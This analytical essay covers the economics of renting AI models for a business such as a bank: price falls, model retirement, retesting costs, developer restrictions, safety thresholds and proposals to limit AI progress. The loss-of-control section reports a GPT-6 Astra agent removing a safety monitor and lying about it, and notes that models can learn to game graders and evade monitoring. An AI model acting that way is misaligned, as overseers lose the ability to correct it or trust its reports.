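Roodman and Bye estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

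Prices fall fastest when an ability is new. At first the cost of reaching a given test score drops by 66% a quarter, but two years later it drops by only 32% a quarter. A task that costs £1 when AI can first do it might therefore cost 34p three months later. The estimates also depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another.

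A firm's bill may not fall if it always buys the newest model. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 launched in June at $10 per million input tokens. By September, Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5 for $4, and Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* ("Moore's law falls short") reports the company's claim that it performs as well as the later Fable 5.1 on many tasks. The saving goes to customers who are content with the level of ability available a few months earlier. The cost of training the leading models has also risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, and developers have to recover that money.

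Self-improvement can't explain most of the fall in prices, which began years before AI led much research. If AI finds efficient methods sooner, prices could fall faster still, but a developer without strong competitors could keep the savings.

### When waiting beats building

Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why a firm should adopt a service now if a cheaper and better one is only weeks or months away. The answer depends on how soon a ready-made model will do what the firm would otherwise build. Let B be the cost of building, d the months it takes, b the monthly benefit and T the months until a ready-made model catches up. Building pays only if

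T > d + B/b.

Suppose the bank could spend £30,000 and three months building a system that reads long complaint files, and the system would then save £5,000 a month. It would recover its cost nine months after work began, so building pays if ready-made models will take longer than that to do the job equally well. The bank should build if they will take twelve months, but wait if faster research at the developers halves that to six.

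Waiting makes most sense for general abilities, such as reading long documents, because developers are working on those anyway. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less, so even an ability unique to the leading models tends to spread quickly. But no developer is working on the bank's rule about lost cards, so the bank would gain nothing by waiting to write down its procedures and test cases. It will need them to judge whichever model it rents.

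### How long a version lasts

A firm that is happy with its current model can't keep renting it indefinitely. The table combines Anthropic's *Model deprecations* with release and shutdown dates for OpenAI's models from endoflife.date, which tracks how long products remain supported.

| Model | Released | Shutdown | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 months |
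| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 | 32 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |

Model lifetimes seem to be getting shorter, but the table exaggerates the trend because it includes recent models only if their developers retire them early. It omits GPT-5.2, for example, which was released in December 2025 and still has no shutdown date. Anthropic's tentative retirement dates for its active models are all at least a year after release.

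Faster self-improvement could plausibly lead developers to retire models sooner, but this is unproven. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, so more frequent releases would increase the pressure to retire old versions. OpenAI released six versions from GPT-5.4 in March 2026 to GPT-6.2 in November, or about one every seven weeks.

Customers may have little time to switch models when a developer retires one. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI's notice period is six months for general models and three for specialised ones, but can be as short as two weeks for preview models. A cloud supplier can have its own timetable. Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, lists automatic upgrades for some of Microsoft's GPT-4o customers from 9 March 2026, three weeks before the model's retirement there. Those customers had to finish testing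 before the upgrade.

### The cost of retesting

A new model can fail for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. Many firms set a parameter called temperature to make a model's answers more or less varied. Newer Claude models reject any setting but the default, and the October 2026 version of Anthropic's interface removed the parameter. An agent that still sends it gets an error.

Subtler changes show up only in use. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch. Firms rarely publish what this testing costs, so the following figures are invented. If the bank repeats the 300-hour check that can detect a halving of mistakes, and pays £40 an hour, testing each new model costs £12,000.

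| How often the bank changes model | Retesting cost per year |
|---|---|
| Every 14 months, when it has to | £10,300 |
| Every 6 months | £24,000 |
| Every 2 months, with most new versions | £72,000 |

Cheaper models don't reduce this cost much. If the bank pays 10p in model fees for each of its 240,000 yearly conversations, its annual bill is £24,000. A 13-fold fall in fees would cut the bill to about £1,850, less than a sixth of the price of one retest. A model could do some of the checking, but somebody would have to check that model too.

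The bank should therefore skip most new versions. A version that saved 2p per conversation would save £400 a month and take 30 months to recover the cost of retesting, which is longer than the version would probably last. A version that prevented one £10 mistake in every 100 conversations would save £2,000 a month and recover that cost in six months.

### What developers hold back

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. It considered models of this class too dangerous for general release because they were very good at finding software weaknesses. About two months later it released two versions of a successor, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small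 group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the public version, passed certain requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Early data showed that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker model, so most customers lost little. But the effect depends on the customer's business. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the restricted subjects include attack techniques, much of biology, attempts to copy the model and some work on building leading AI models. The article advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development for now, so a drug company paid for a leading model that it couldn't use for its main work.

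The bank could be affected too, because the safety checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A note about a fraud technique might trigger a block even if the customer's question was harmless. In Anthropic's own apps, another model then answers, but a firm that connects its own software has to set up this fallback itself. Until it does, the software receives a response that is marked as successful and includes a reason for stopping. The bank's control code could mistake this for a finished reply if it looks only for error messages.

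One of the restrictions was secret at first. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Fable 5 would give weaker answers to requests about building advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it apologised and made the restriction visible. Its explanation, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), was that users can probe visible safeguards, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. That may be true, but a customer testing a model with a hidden limit can't tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's actual ability, and so could misjudge what it can do.

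Access to the strongest models can also come with new terms. Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models that are at least as capable, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In August, OpenAI announced its own restricted tiers for approved security work, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in its *Changelog*.

Even without deliberate restrictions, a developer's best model is usually ahead of what it sells, because staff can use a new model while the company is still testing it, adding safeguards and finding enough computers to serve it. thezvi notes that OpenAI's pretraining record already includes an internal model well beyond GPT-6.2. The lead is roughly the pace of progress multiplied by the delay before release. If the pace doubles and the delay stays at three months, customers are as far behind as they would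 have been with a six-month delay at the old pace. The developer may also use its better model to compete with them.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted its work on new models twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. To work on safety and security, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged a competitive disadvantage, but the company hasn't quantified it.

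Neither pause has a documented effect on customers. Existing models remained on sale, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol during the September pause, on the 22nd and the 29th. Pausing research affects products only later, and a two-week pause is too short to distinguish from an ordinary delay. But in a year-long pause, customers might not get the better or cheaper models they had budgeted for, though they would have longer to use the models they had already tested.

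### Why a deployer can't manage loss of control alone

Loss of control means people can no longer reliably monitor, correct or stop an AI system. Self-improvement could bring it about gradually. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' wishes, and Anthropic warns that such behaviour could become more common and harder to understand as models build their successors. In one small failure that OpenAI disclosed in October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

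A bank sees only the finished model, not the agents that helped to build it, and a model that has learned what its grader rewards may pass both the developer's tests and the bank's. The necessary oversight happens inside the developer. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic proposes three measures of how fast AI is advancing") describes monitoring of more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time. The monitors blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. In one week of July, Anthropic used 6% of its research and development computing for safety. Customers can't check whether the monitors missed anything, or whether 6% is enough.

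A bank can still limit the damage its own agent could do, for instance by capping payments in software the agent can't edit and training staff to take over if the bank has to switch it off. A second supplier would help if only one company's models were faulty. But none of this protects the bank from a system that escapes control elsewhere and attacks the payment networks or power supply the bank depends on. Developers and governments are responsible for preventing that.

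### Thresholds for self-improvement

Developers set out in their safety frameworks which abilities would require stronger safeguards. The table gives the 2025 thresholds from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's framework. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety rules in August 2026, so its current wording may differ.

| Developer | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
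|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years of progress in one |
| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and at a separate level, AI that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI at a similar cost |

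A developer that had doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speed in OpenAI's "Critical" level. The consequences of crossing the two thresholds also differ. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development at "Critical" until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic seems to have crossed its own threshold already, yet Anthropic's models are still on sale. So when a developer crosses a threshold, a deployer can't assume that it is about to lose access to the models, or that somebody outside the company has judged them safe.

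### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on AI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first suggested that developers agree not to pass certain capability levels until they could monitor AI better, for example with a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes two principles that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, set out on 30 November. The first is that the industry should limit how far AI may exceed human abilities and adjust the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each level.

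The limits would be set using perplexity, the measure in OpenAI's pretraining record, along with other tests. Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare because developers use different test data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the published data but argued that a limit on pretraining loss, the logarithmic form of perplexity, would restrict the wrong models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal") gives the figures he used, with ability measured on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index:

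| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was 12 points more capable. Kaplan also expects developers to work around such a limit with more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards. He prefers a mix of ability tests after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working within the companies. He also suggests that developers wait before using a new model internally to build the next one.

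Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using pretraining loss alone, but a weaker one against OpenAI's full proposal, which combines pretraining loss with other evaluations. Both companies accept that somebody should measure progress and compare it with the available safeguards, but neither has named a level at which it would stop.

### The case for slowing down, and the case against

The main argument for slowing down is that monitoring and safety research may not keep pace with AI that improves itself. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI has said it doesn't yet know how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). A slower process would also give governments and other institutions more time to prepare, and it would make mistakes easier to reverse because fewer later models would depend on them.

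One argument against a slowdown is that it could delay medical and scientific advances. Another is that if only careful developers slowed down, less careful ones would catch up, which Anthropic thinks could leave everyone less safe. An agreement to slow down would also need verification, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic helps create the race it complains about, because its rapid progress pushes others to hurry.

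There is a strong case against one company pausing alone, but a much weaker one against a coordinated limit that others can verify. Customers could probably bear such a limit, because developers could keep making existing abilities cheaper and more reliable, and most firms still have plenty to learn about using them. But nobody has yet built the means to verify compliance.

### Three futures for a deployer

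Anthropic describes three ways AI development could go. Progress could stall, it could keep compounding while people set the direction, or AI could take over the whole process and build its own successors. Anthropic considers the first unlikely and thinks the evidence points to the second. The table's entries on consequences for deployers are inferences.

| | Competition | Dependence on suppliers | Oversight |
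|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Rivals can rent equally good models, so procedures and service matter more | Falls as open models catch up and versions last longer | The firm's tests stay useful for longer |
| Gains compound under human direction | Firms that can test and adopt new versions quickly pull ahead | Rises as the best models and the rules for using them change more often | The firm's own reviewers become the bottleneck |
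| AI builds its successors | Access to the strongest systems could outweigh most other advantages | Could become extreme if few developers have such systems | The firm can limit its own agents but must rely on others to judge the models |

Businesses would keep changing even if AI progress stalled. Anthropic argues that with today's models, a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, because each employee directs many agents. In the second future, it expects 100 people to do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. These are forecasts, and the larger gains would be hard to reach. A hundredfold gain would require AI to remove 99% of the human time. At the bank, approvals, complaints and conversations with worried customers could easily take up more than the remaining 1%.

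The third future is the hardest to plan for. The speed of AI development would depend mainly on computing power, but Anthropic points out that drug trials, elections and personal trust would still take time. A bank's licences and audits would also take time. A competitor with much better AI might design a new account in an hour and then wait months for permission to offer it. Software firms have less protection because their competitors face fewer such delays.

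### Would all customers gain equally?

Some gains spread widely. Anyone can rent the cheaper models, and firms that can't afford the best one this year can often get similar ability next year. A small company may benefit more than a large one if it can now afford work that used to require a whole department.

But developers don't sell everything to everyone. The firms Anthropic chose for Mythos Preview could look for weaknesses in their software before others had a comparable tool. A drug developer gets less from Fable 5 than a bank does, and a start-up that builds AI models faces restrictions that Anthropic's own researchers don't. Goldman reported that Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that the restrictions on AI development increase the imbalance of power. Anthropic imposed them to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its rules, but they also protect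 its lead.

Larger firms also have an advantage, because retesting costs about the same whether a firm handles a thousand conversations or a million. The bank's £12,000 retest adds 5p to the cost of each conversation over a year, but it would add only a twentieth of a penny for a competitor with a hundred times as many. The competitor can afford to try every major release, while the bank has to choose one or two a year and may miss the version that would have helped it most.
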